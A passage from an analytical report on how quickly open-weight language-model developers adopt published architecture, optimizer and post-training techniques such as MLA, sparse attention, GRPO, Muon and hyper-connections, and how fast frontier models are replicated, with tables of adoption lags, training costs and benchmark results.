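| Multi-token prediction | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 | 8 at most (GLM-4.5) |
| DSA | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| RoPE scaling (YaRN) | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 9 | – |
| Reasoning training with GRPO | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 14 | 3 |

Some of these lags depend on which models count. The lag for small experts would fall from 15 months to two if we included Databricks's DBRX, which has moderately small experts. But DBRX came out in March 2024, probably too soon after DeepSeek's January paper to be a response to it. RoPE scaling reached Alibaba's Qwen-7B in two months, but a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor match for the others in the table.

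The last column supports the claim only weakly. The lags for small experts and reasoning training both end with Qwen3-235B, so they differ only because R1 came out a month after V3. Alibaba had also worked on both techniques before DeepSeek's releases. One could also count the reasoning lag from September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 and gave competitors a reason to start. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that several laboratories followed o1 with reasoning models within months. Counted from o1's announcement, Qwen3's lag is seven months, the same as MLA's after V3.

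The number of adopters is better evidence. Within six months of R1, five of the 16 large-model developers on the earlier list had released a model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning: Alibaba, Xiaomi, Mistral, MiniMax and Moonshot. Within six months of V3, only Moonshot is known to have released a model with MLA, and only Xiaomi one with multi-token prediction. Only Z.ai had adopted DSA six months after V3.2-Exp. All these counts include small models. Moonshot and Alibaba were training reasoning models before R1, so perhaps only three of the five were responding to it, but that is still more than the one adopter counted for each of the other techniques.

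TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1, went online four days after R1. Hobbyists tried RoPE scaling about as quickly, so fast small-scale reproduction is not unique to post-training, and TinyZero does not belong in this comparison.

### What a full-size run costs

DeepSeek has published the computing time for both V3 and R1, on the same type of chip.

| Training run | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
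|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, including training data | 46,000 | $0.09 million |

V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, including 5,000 for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000, or about 5% of that. The difference in calendar time matters as much as the money. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips in a little over eight days. V3's pretraining would have taken about seven months on the same chips.

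*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures for V3. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated the training time from the numbers of parameters and tokens, and got about 2.5 million chip-hours. V3 also took little compute by the standards of its time. Meta used 30.84 million hours on faster chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

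However, the comparison makes post-training look cheaper than it is. The V3 figures leave out earlier research and test runs, and the R1 figures leave out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips. More importantly, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* stresses, R1 started from V3's base model. A developer can try the recipe for 5% of the price only if it already has a strong base model or can download one.

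### Who can afford to test an architecture change

Developers test a new architecture on small models before pretraining a flagship with it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such experiments use. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. Using the paper that introduced each one, he added up the arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train every model in its experiments and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

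Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute, because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Among the rest, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett estimates that a legal limit on compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, whether it was set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

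Most of the techniques in this comparison are in the half that required more compute. The next table converts some of Barnett's estimates into time on one server with eight H100s, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1 week |
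| Load balancing with a bias | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 10 days |
| Larger RoPE base | 1.0 × 10²² | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeekMoE (small experts) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| MLA | 1.6 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | 3.9 × 10²³ | almost 4 years |

A university group could repeat the GQA experiments in a week, but only a company with hundreds of chips could repeat the MLA experiments in a reasonable time. For such a company, MLA is more expensive to adopt than a post-training recipe mainly because a pretraining run has to follow the experiments. The experiments themselves used about 5% of the compute that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates for training V3, and R1's chip-hours were a similar fraction of V3's.

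Barnett's figures are a rough guide to an adopter's costs. They omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the originators spent more. An adopter may spend less because it can skip what the originator has already established. OLMoE's developers, for example, settled on small experts after runs of 130 billion tokens. Barnett also left out post-training, so his catalogue can't show directly whether post-training methods are cheaper to develop.

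A small-scale test may also be misleading. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable changes help little, or even do harm, in small models. His example is multi-query attention, the predecessor of GQA in which all query heads share one set of keys and values. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on models too small for memory to be a problem, so the benefit became obvious only later. Multi-token prediction also fits this pattern, since it made Meta's small models worse but improved its large ones.

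Josephson's own tests used a model of only 165 million parameters, so his classification of the large-scale techniques rests mostly on published papers. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* is consistent with that classification. It attributes 91% of the total efficiency gain, extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from older recurrent networks to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data.

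Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress, while Josephson expects them to slow the most important advances. They disagree less than it seems, because Barnett counts innovations and Josephson weighs them by their benefit. Josephson's point also helps explain why most developers waited for V3 before trusting MLA.

### How easily a developer can reverse the decision

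A failed post-training run sets a developer back a few days or weeks, whereas an architecture that fails at full size wastes the whole pretraining run. Moonshot kept DeepSeek-V3's structure for Kimi K2 with this risk in mind.

Reversibility also helps explain why multi-token prediction spread faster than MLA. A developer can delete the multi-token prediction module. Developers can convert an existing model to MLA, but Moonshot and Z.ai pretrained new models with it instead.

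DSA is the main evidence against this explanation, because it suggests that being able to undo a change doesn't give a developer much reason to make it. A developer can add DSA to a finished model and keep the old version if the result is disappointing. But only four of the 16 developers had adopted DSA after 14 months, and at least four had adopted MLA within 14 months of V3.

### Software for running the model

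New attention designs need new serving software, whereas a model with new post-training runs on the same software as its predecessor. This probably delayed the adoption of MLA in 2024, when SGLang's developers were still building fast support for it. The lack of software can't explain much of the delay after V3, because fast support existed by then.

Reinforcement learning needs special software too, because the system has to generate thousands of long answers and then train on them. Open-source libraries could already do this when R1 came out, and Hugging Face added GRPO to its library within days. So post-training had an advantage in early 2025 partly because others had already done the engineering. A method that needed a new kind of training system would have spread more slowly.

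### How often developers release new designs

Developers usually reuse an architecture for several releases, and each release is a chance to use a new post-training method. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and its next new architecture, K3, in July 2026. In between, Raschka's changelog lists K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, which all use K2's architecture but may not share the same pretrained weights. Z.ai followed GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, which differs only in its post-training. GLM-5.2 came next, but the changelog doesn't make clear whether it also changed only the post-training. The clearest case is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has the same base model as V2.5.

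A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a developer fixes a new design every T months, a technique that appears at a random time has to wait T/2 months on average for the next one. Training then takes another P months, so the expected lag is

T/2 + P.

For new architectures at Moonshot, T was 12 months, so the average wait was six months, and pretraining (P) would add at least two more. For post-training, the four releases after K2 (including K3) came about three months apart on average, so the wait would be one and a half months, plus a few weeks of training. The difference is at least six months, which is more than the four-month gap between MLA and reasoning training in the last column of the first table. Release schedules could therefore explain the whole gap, even if developers were equally keen on both kinds of technique.

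Moonshot's record is consistent with this. The company had to wait for K3, its next new design, to adopt LatentMoE, but it added DSA in an update to K3 only 100 days later.

### Muon's route from a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2, is a useful test case because it changes how pretraining adjusts the weights but not the model's structure, so it is neither an architecture change nor a post-training method. According to the blogger varunneal, it came from the Modded NanoGPT "speedrun", an open contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible.

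Most developers had used AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. It keeps a running total M of recent gradients, which indicate how the weights should change to reduce the error. Any such matrix can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ contains the strength of each independent direction of change. Muon removes Σ and uses roughly UVᵀ, so directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all get a strength of 1. Rare but useful directions then have as much influence as the dominant ones. In *Kimi K2*, the full update for a matrix with n rows and m columns is

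W ← W − η (0.2 · √max(n, m) · UVᵀ + λW),

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large. The typical entry of UVᵀ has a size of about 1/√max(n, m), so the factor in front brings it to 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. AdamW's updates are about that size, which lets a developer keep much of its existing setup.

Trying Muon was very cheap. *Muon optimizer*, the PyPI page that distributes the code, reports that Muon was used to train a model to the level of GPT-2 XL for $175 of compute. Speedrun contestants also had to beat a public record time, which made their claims easy to check. Keller Jordan, Muon's main inventor, has said that he trusts only speedruns when judging new optimizers.

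The evidence from small models left doubts about Muon. Its GitHub page said in December 2024 that anyone switching from AdamW should need to tune only Muon's learning rate, but Crawshaw (2026) quotes a user from that autumn who found Muon fast but very hard to tune. In February 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reported that, with weight decay and the scaling factor added, Muon worked without further tuning and needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot tested this in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. In April 2025, *Dion* said that in a model the size of Llama 3 405B, existing software would make chips repeat much of Muon's extra computation.

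Moonshot released K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon, in July 2025, about nine months after the optimizer appeared. It first had to develop QK-Clip to fix Muon's instability. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 soon afterwards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used it too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW in models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, though one type of layer trained better with AdamW.

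A developer can't easily reverse a choice of optimizer after pretraining. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that in Moonshot's tests, Muon did no better than AdamW at fine-tuning a public model, and that the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers remains an open problem. Muon therefore shares the main disadvantage of an architecture change. Muon and MLA both reached a flagship in K2, after Moonshot had tested both in Moonlight. Muon took five months less from publication to K2 than MLA did, but because K2's schedule set the date for both, that difference reflects when the techniques appeared more than how attractive they were.

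### Whether cost or training stage predicts speed

The training stage is a poor predictor of how soon other developers first use a technique. GRPO, a post-training method, took seven months, while the architectural techniques took between two months (RoPE scaling) and eight (multi-token prediction). The effort needed to try a technique is a better predictor. RoPE scaling and Muon were the easiest pretraining or architecture changes to try, and other developers first used them after two months and about four months, respectively. MLA and DSA, which need more work, took four and five months.

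GRPO is the exception, since it took few resources to try and still attracted little interest for 11 months. R1 then raised the gain developers expected from trying it, although the resources needed stayed the same. Muon had the opposite history, because the speedrun gave a clear result from the start. Developers may adopt a technique quickly when trying it takes few resources relative to the gain they expect, and the training stage may matter mainly because it affects how many are needed. This is only a guess, because it rests on seven or eight techniques, most of them from one company.

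If this explanation is right, post-training recipes could lose some of their advantage as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive. Xiaomi already spent far more on this training for MiMo-V2.6-Pro than for the previous version. If a recipe's benefit appears only after a very large run, a small developer would find it as hard to test as MLA was.

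## Which published architectures did open developers not adopt, and why?

Resources and expected gains may explain how quickly a technique spreads, but some published architectures have hardly spread, and others spread only after a long delay. The table shows how many of the 138 models in the December 2026 copy of Raschka's gallery use each of nine techniques.

| Technique | Published | Outcome | Models in the gallery |
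|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet's ternary weights | February 2024 | Few others use it | None found |
| Mixture-of-Depths | April 2024 | Few others use it | None found |
| Differential Transformer | October 2024 | Few others use it | 2, from Motif and Olala |
| Lightning attention | 2024 | MiniMax tried it and dropped it | 2, both from InclusionAI |
| Mamba layers | December 2023 | NVIDIA is the main user | 8, including 6 from NVIDIA |
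| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention | April 2026 | DeepSeek is the main user | 4, including 1 from Baidu |
| Qwen Sparse Attention | August 2026 | Alibaba is the only user | 1 |
| Hyper-connections | September 2024 | Developers adopted it late | At least 8, from 5 developers |
| Linear-attention hybrids | 2020 (linear attention) | Developers adopted it late | 23 |

The evidence is weakest for BitNet and Mixture-of-Depths. The gallery's table of mechanisms covers only attention, which neither technique changes. Neither technique appears on the cards for models released from late April to late November 2026, but a card can omit a feature.

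### Three techniques with few users

Microsoft's BitNet restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1. Each weight therefore takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, about a tenth of the memory of an ordinary 16-bit weight. However, a developer has to train the model this way from the start, and current AI chips have no special circuits for ternary arithmetic. Developers can get much of the memory saving more easily by rounding ordinary weights to 4 or 8 bits. MiniMax, for example, trained M3.1-Flash to tolerate such rounding.

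Mixture-of-Depths, from Google DeepMind, saves computation by letting some tokens skip a layer. A router ranks all the tokens in a text and sends only the top share through the layer. This is awkward when the model generates text, because the router can't rank a token against later ones that don't exist yet. Meituan's LongCat-2.5 gets a similar effect inside a mixture of experts. Each layer has 768 ordinary experts and 128 "identity" experts, which return their input unchanged, so a token needs less computation when the router picks identity experts.

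In the Differential Transformer, also from Microsoft, each head computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses the difference:

output = (A₁ − λA₂) V,

where V contains the values and λ is a learned number. Attention that both sets give to irrelevant tokens cancels out. The Korean developer Motif combined this idea with MLA-style compression in Motif 3 Beta, a model with 314 billion parameters. Olala's version is in a model with only 6.8 billion.

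### What happens when researchers retest published ideas

Many published improvements may not work outside the setting where their inventors tested them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens. They kept the training settings the same for nearly every version and held either the parameter count or the computation roughly constant. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

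Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This last group is worrying because it suggests that a technique's success can depend on software details that a paper doesn't mention. Simple coding errors are a less likely explanation for the failures, since Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied found them correct.

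Several of the helpful changes later became standard, including SwiGLU (a feed-forward layer with a learned gate) and RMS normalization (a simpler way to rescale a layer's numbers). Both are now part of the usual Llama-style design. Mixtures of experts also did well.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. (Their headline figure of 20 includes the unchanged baseline.) They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order and scored it by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which indicates how much scores vary by chance.

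Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements and five harmful changes remained. The next table compares some of their results, in percentage points relative to the baseline, with each change's use in the gallery.

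| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | Users in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 | None found |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | Training failed | None found |
| QK-norm | +0.5 | +1.4 | Many, including MiniMax and StepFun |
| Gated attention with QK-norm | +0.3 | Not tested | At least 8 of the 16 large-model developers use gated attention |
| Differential attention | −0.5 | Not tested | Motif and Olala |
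| Hyper-connections | −2.0 | Training failed | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Motif and Baidu |
| Attention residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 | Moonshot and Thinking Machines |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 | None found |

Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, had the best result at 1.2 billion parameters. HybridNorm came second, but its training broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds. The seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. At least over this small range of sizes, unstable training was a bigger problem than gains disappearing as models grew.

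The results predict adoption poorly. Softpick has no known users in the gallery, while five developers use some form of hyper-connections in much larger models. One reason is that Zhao and colleagues could build only part of the original hyper-connections in their codebase, while the developers in the table use revised versions. Zhao and colleagues also didn't tune the settings for each change. Their training texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect a benefit that appears only on long texts.

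Because of these limits, a technique's failure in this test is weak evidence against using it in a flagship model. But a developer reading only the original papers would have even less evidence, since Türkoğlu found controlled comparisons for just 19 of 73 novelty claims in technical reports.

### Why MiniMax dropped lightning attention

Lightning attention is a fast form of linear attention, which avoids comparing each query with every earlier key. If the model skips the step that turns scores into weights, it can rearrange the attention sum:

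Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = Sᵀ q, where S = Σⱼ kⱼ vⱼᵀ.

The model then stores only the matrix S and updates it with each new token. For a head with 128 numbers per key and value, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores that many after 64 tokens. But all earlier tokens share the one matrix, so the model can't always recover exactly what a particular token contained.

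MiniMax used lightning attention in MiniMax-01 in January 2025 and in M1 that June, with ordinary attention in one of every eight layers, but M2, released in October, used ordinary attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained why in a post that *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) dates to 25 October. LMSYS (2025) published MiniMax's explanation on its blog in early November, when it announced SGLang's support for M2.

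Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the mixed design had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including in MiniMax's small-scale tests. At larger scale, the model was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires finding one fact and using it to look up another. MiniMax created a test for this weakness and improved the design until the gap seemed to close. But MiniMax did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses.

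The software was also immature. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun wrote that many linear designs left chips idle while data loaded, even during training. The designs were also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, which had caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning. MiniMax still had to make them work with prefix caching (reusing stored results when requests start with the same text) and speculative decoding.

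MiniMax has not published figures comparing lightning attention with full attention for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for another rejected design, which used sliding windows in some layers. The last three rows of the table show scores after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
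| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from supplied materials | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer-service tasks, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer-service tasks, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The more efficient design performed worse mainly on long texts, which matter for agents. Its MMLU results showed no loss.

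MiniMax had converted a model that began training with full attention, so these results don't show that sliding windows are a bad choice in general. Sun explained that many of the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. Google and OpenAI have released models with sliding windows.

### The case against linear layers in general

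Other research gives some support to MiniMax's concern about multi-hop reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of several mixtures of linear and ordinary attention made two-hop reasoning reliable. It doesn't give figures for these runs, and the result alone doesn't show that full attention would have succeeded. The paper also found that linear layers were worse at retrieving a fact from earlier text, even with only about 4,000 tokens of background. This is a good reason to keep some ordinary attention layers.

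*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a related limit for blocks that combine recurrent layers with one attention layer. To chain lookups together, such a block needs a capacity that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. The limit also applies to sparse attention, where the attention layer can read only a few selected tokens. But the proof covers a single block, and real models stack many.

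### How linear-attention hybrids spread anyway

MiniMax's reversal briefly raised doubts about efficient attention in general. In an article on 30 October, Scholak, whose team was building hybrid models, asked whether MiniMax had "killed" efficient attention. He revised the article the next day to cover Moonshot's new Kimi Linear, which mixes linear and ordinary attention.

By December 2026, the gallery had 23 models with linear-attention layers. Thirteen came from three developers: Alibaba (six), InclusionAI (four) and Moonshot (three). At least three others started from Alibaba's or Moonshot's weights and inherited the design. Five of the 16 large-model developers have used these layers: those three, Z.ai and Upstage. Z.ai used them only in GLM-5.3-Flash and left them out of GLM-5.4 three months later.

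Most of these models use an improved form of linear attention. Lightning attention adds each new key and value to the matrix S and lets old entries fade at a fixed rate. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses, first checks what S already returns for the new key and then corrects the difference:

S ← αS + βk(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ.

For each token, the model sets α, which controls how much it forgets, and β, which controls the size of the correction. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) lets different parts of the matrix fade at different rates. These changes may reduce the problem MiniMax had, but no published comparison shows that they solve it in a flagship-size model.

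Newer hybrids also tend to keep more ordinary attention than MiniMax did. Alibaba, Moonshot and Upstage use it, or a sparse version, in about a quarter of the layers. The main exception is InclusionAI, which kept ordinary attention in only one of every eight layers in two models with a trillion parameters each. Both used lightning attention and came out after MiniMax had abandoned it. InclusionAI switched to KDA in August 2026.

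The memory savings are large. The gallery estimates that Ling 2.6, InclusionAI's second lightning model, needs 11.2 KiB of KV cache per token, compared with 68.6 KiB for Kimi K2.7 Code, which uses MLA in every layer.

Mamba layers keep a fixed-size memory and serve much the same purpose as Gated DeltaNet and KDA, but have spread less widely. Six of the gallery's eight Mamba models come from NVIDIA. The other two are the German-English Soofi S, which reuses NVIDIA's architecture unchanged, and Olala, which uses a newer version called Mamba-3. The gallery omits some earlier adopters, such as Falcon Mamba from 2024. Mamba may have spread less because developers who wanted recurrent layers could choose one of those alternatives instead.

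### Why several developers built their own sparse attention

MiniMax released M3 in June 2026, eight months after M2, with MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) in 57 of its 60 layers. Unlike linear attention, MSA keeps every token's key and value, so a later token can still read any of them exactly. Like DSA, it reduces computation but not memory use.

MSA divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small indexer scores the tokens, gives each block the score of its best token, and picks 16 blocks. The main attention therefore reads at most 2,048 tokens, the same number as in DSA. MSA chooses blocks separately for each group of heads in GQA, whereas DSA makes one choice for all heads.

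*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well with MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) as with grouped-query attention (GQA). With a million tokens of context, MSA reduced attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4. It read the prompt 14.2 times as fast and wrote text 7.6 times as fast. To get these speeds, MiniMax had to write new kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. The kernel for picking blocks was four to five times as fast as the standard one.

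Several other developers have also designed their own versions.

| Design | First model | What each new token reads | Developers using it besides the originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | Up to 2,048 separate tokens | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention | April 2026 | Compressed summaries of earlier text | 1 |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | June 2026 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | 0 |
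| Qwen Sparse Attention | August 2026 | Small blocks, chosen once for all heads | 0 |
| StepFun's sparse GQA | September 2026 | The top 512 choices, with a block size of 8 | 0 |
| LongCat Sparse Attention | November 2026 | Up to 2,048 tokens, chosen once for two layers | 0 |

A developer's existing attention design seems to influence which sparse version it chooses. MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun all built theirs on GQA, while nearly all DSA models use MLA. Lai and colleagues say they wanted to reuse existing software and hardware as much as possible, and that reading whole blocks suits chips better than collecting scattered tokens. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's design compresses the indexer's keys before scoring them, which reduces the compute needed for the search.

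Developers may also like being credited with a technique of their own, but the reports give no way to test this. The technical reasons are enough to explain most of the variety.

DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention goes further than the others because it also shrinks the stored content. By the gallery's estimate, V4-Pro's cache takes 9.62 KiB per token. Only Baidu has adopted the design, using the more heavily compressed form in 37 of ERNIE 5.5 Flash's 43 layers. A developer that copied V4 would already have an outdated design, since DeepSeek replaced it less than five months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses a revised version, called CSA2, in 38 of its 40 layers.

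### How DeepSeek made hyper-connections usable

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, x ← x + F(x). This "residual connection" lets information pass through many layers without much distortion. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers published in September 2024, widen this path into several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes the update as

X ← B X + C F(A X),

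where X contains the streams, A combines them into the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output, and B mixes the streams with each other. The model learns how to do all three.

The mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply from layer to layer. If B enlarged a signal by just 5% in each of 61 layers, the signal would grow about 20-fold. At DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) solved this in *mHC* by restricting B to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. If two streams have values of 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its own value and receives 30% of the other's, they become 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the signal can't grow however many layers there are.

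DeepSeek tested mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) on models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, according to IBM Think. It then used mHC in V4 in April 2026, 19 months after ByteDance's paper on hyper-connections. Motif followed in July, Z.ai and Tencent in August, and Baidu in November, each with mHC or another variant of hyper-connections. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek had already used hyper-connections in V3, but *DeepSeek-V4* lists them among the changes since V3.

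Instability was probably the main obstacle, since *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also describes it as inherent in the original hyper-connections design. Another obstacle was that mHC needs custom kernels to compute its restricted matrices quickly, as *KromHC* (2026) points out in proposing a different construction.

Moonshot instead tried to improve the residual path with attention residuals, which let a layer use the outputs of several earlier layers and learn how much weight to give each. Raschka cites Moonshot's finding that this gave small but consistent improvements in Kimi K3, with about 4% training overhead and 2% inference overhead. Thinking Machines adopted attention residuals in November 2026, eight months after Moonshot's paper.

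### Which explanations fit best

Adoption seems to depend most on whether an architecture works reliably in full-size models. Hyper-connections spread once DeepSeek had made them stable and used them in a leading model, and MiniMax gave up lightning attention because it couldn't be sure of the quality. Gains don't necessarily disappear at scale, though. Small tests made lightning attention look better than it was, but may have made attention residuals look worse than they are.

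A lack of kernels delays adoption, but publishing them doesn't guarantee it. MiniMax has published its MSA kernel, but no other developer in the gallery has used MSA so far.

Developers also have less reason to experiment when the default works well, which helps explain why some kept GQA instead of adopting MLA. IBM's Granite 4.1, for example, uses plain GQA in all 64 layers, and IBM improved the model through post-training. Some teams use a familiar architecture as a control. Datology used the same 48-layer backbone as a Qwen3 model for a study of training data, which makes it easier to attribute the results to the data.

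### How to tell "declined" from "not yet"

As with DSA, the best evidence that a developer chose not to adopt a technique is what it released after it had time to respond, and what it used instead.

By this standard, most large developers have passed over the Differential Transformer. All 16 released a large model at least 16 months after its publication, but only Motif is known to have used it. Qwen Sparse Attention was only three months old in December 2026, which is much too soon to judge. By comparison, Moonshot took seven months to release its own flagship based on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention had been out for just over seven months, so its lack of adopters is only slightly more informative. Moonshot more clearly decided against mHC, because K3 uses attention residuals where mHC would go.

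Open developers can adopt an idea after neglecting it for years. The Universal Transformer, published in 2018, runs the same layers repeatedly. When Narang and colleagues tested it, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. They then tried 25 other configurations, and Zhao and colleagues report that 23 of them still did worse. In 2021 the idea could have been listed as rejected, but the gallery now includes at least five models that repeat some or all of their layers, though their designs differ from the original. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.4, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice.

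### Why reports rarely describe rejected designs

Technical reports describe finished models, so developers have little reason to cover what they left out. Publishing a failed experiment can also save competitors money. Outsiders learned about MiniMax's sliding-window experiments partly by accident, because the company had left the code in M2's public release and people asked why the model didn't use it.

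A convincing negative result also takes a lot of computation. Sun notes that harder tasks need far more computation to distinguish a difference from chance, and that a change in the training data can reverse the previous month's result. A team may have enough evidence to choose another design but not enough to publish. MiniMax trained its sliding-window variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens and published its tables seven months after M2.

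## Can adoption lags forecast how soon a frontier technique will be replicated?

Adoption lags can support a rough forecast, but most of those measured so far are for techniques published in full. When a closed lab develops a new model, competitors may know little more than what it can do. In the two best-documented such cases, someone came close to the original within two to seven months. A rough calculation from the available cases gives a middle estimate of about nine months for both published and unpublished techniques, if anyone copies them at all.

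### Choosing which past cases to compare

A forecaster can start from a base rate, in this case the typical adoption lag of similar earlier techniques, and then adjust for whatever makes the new one unusual. The forecast depends heavily on which earlier techniques count as similar (the "comparison class").

The adoption lag for multi-head latent attention (MLA) is a poor guide to how soon an unpublished technique will be replicated. Moonshot had DeepSeek's report, code and weights, so it only had to decide whether to use the design. When OpenAI announced o1, competitors also had to work out what OpenAI had done.

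Adoption of a published technique is also easier to confirm than replication of an unpublished one. A model's configuration file shows whether it uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), but when a technique is unpublished, outsiders can compare only the results, which a competitor may match with another method. The table lists the main attempts to match a model without having its weights.

| Original | Later model | What competitors had | Months |
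|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher, a better model | Full description | 7 |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, about equal, weights on request | Full description | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | Outline of the architecture | 7 |
| o1 | R1-Lite-Preview, equal to o1-preview in mathematics | Results and hints | 2 |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1, comparable, weights released | Results and hints | 4 |

The cost of training explains more of the differences in replication time than secrecy does. GPT-3 took the longest to copy even though OpenAI had published its method, and the fastest copy was of o1, about which OpenAI had revealed the least.

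### Why GPT-3 took 23 months to copy

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in 2022. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by that December. The first successful attempt to explicitly replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, and researchers could apply to download it.

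In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published the architecture, training process and settings. He concluded that the main obstacle to replication was access to compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and the whole project $49 million in compute, with wide margins of error. To replicate the model, Meta paid about $1.7 million for its final run and $6 million in total, partly because it had better chips. EleutherAI had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

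DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, they didn't know how useful one would be until they saw GPT-3. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to build one, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

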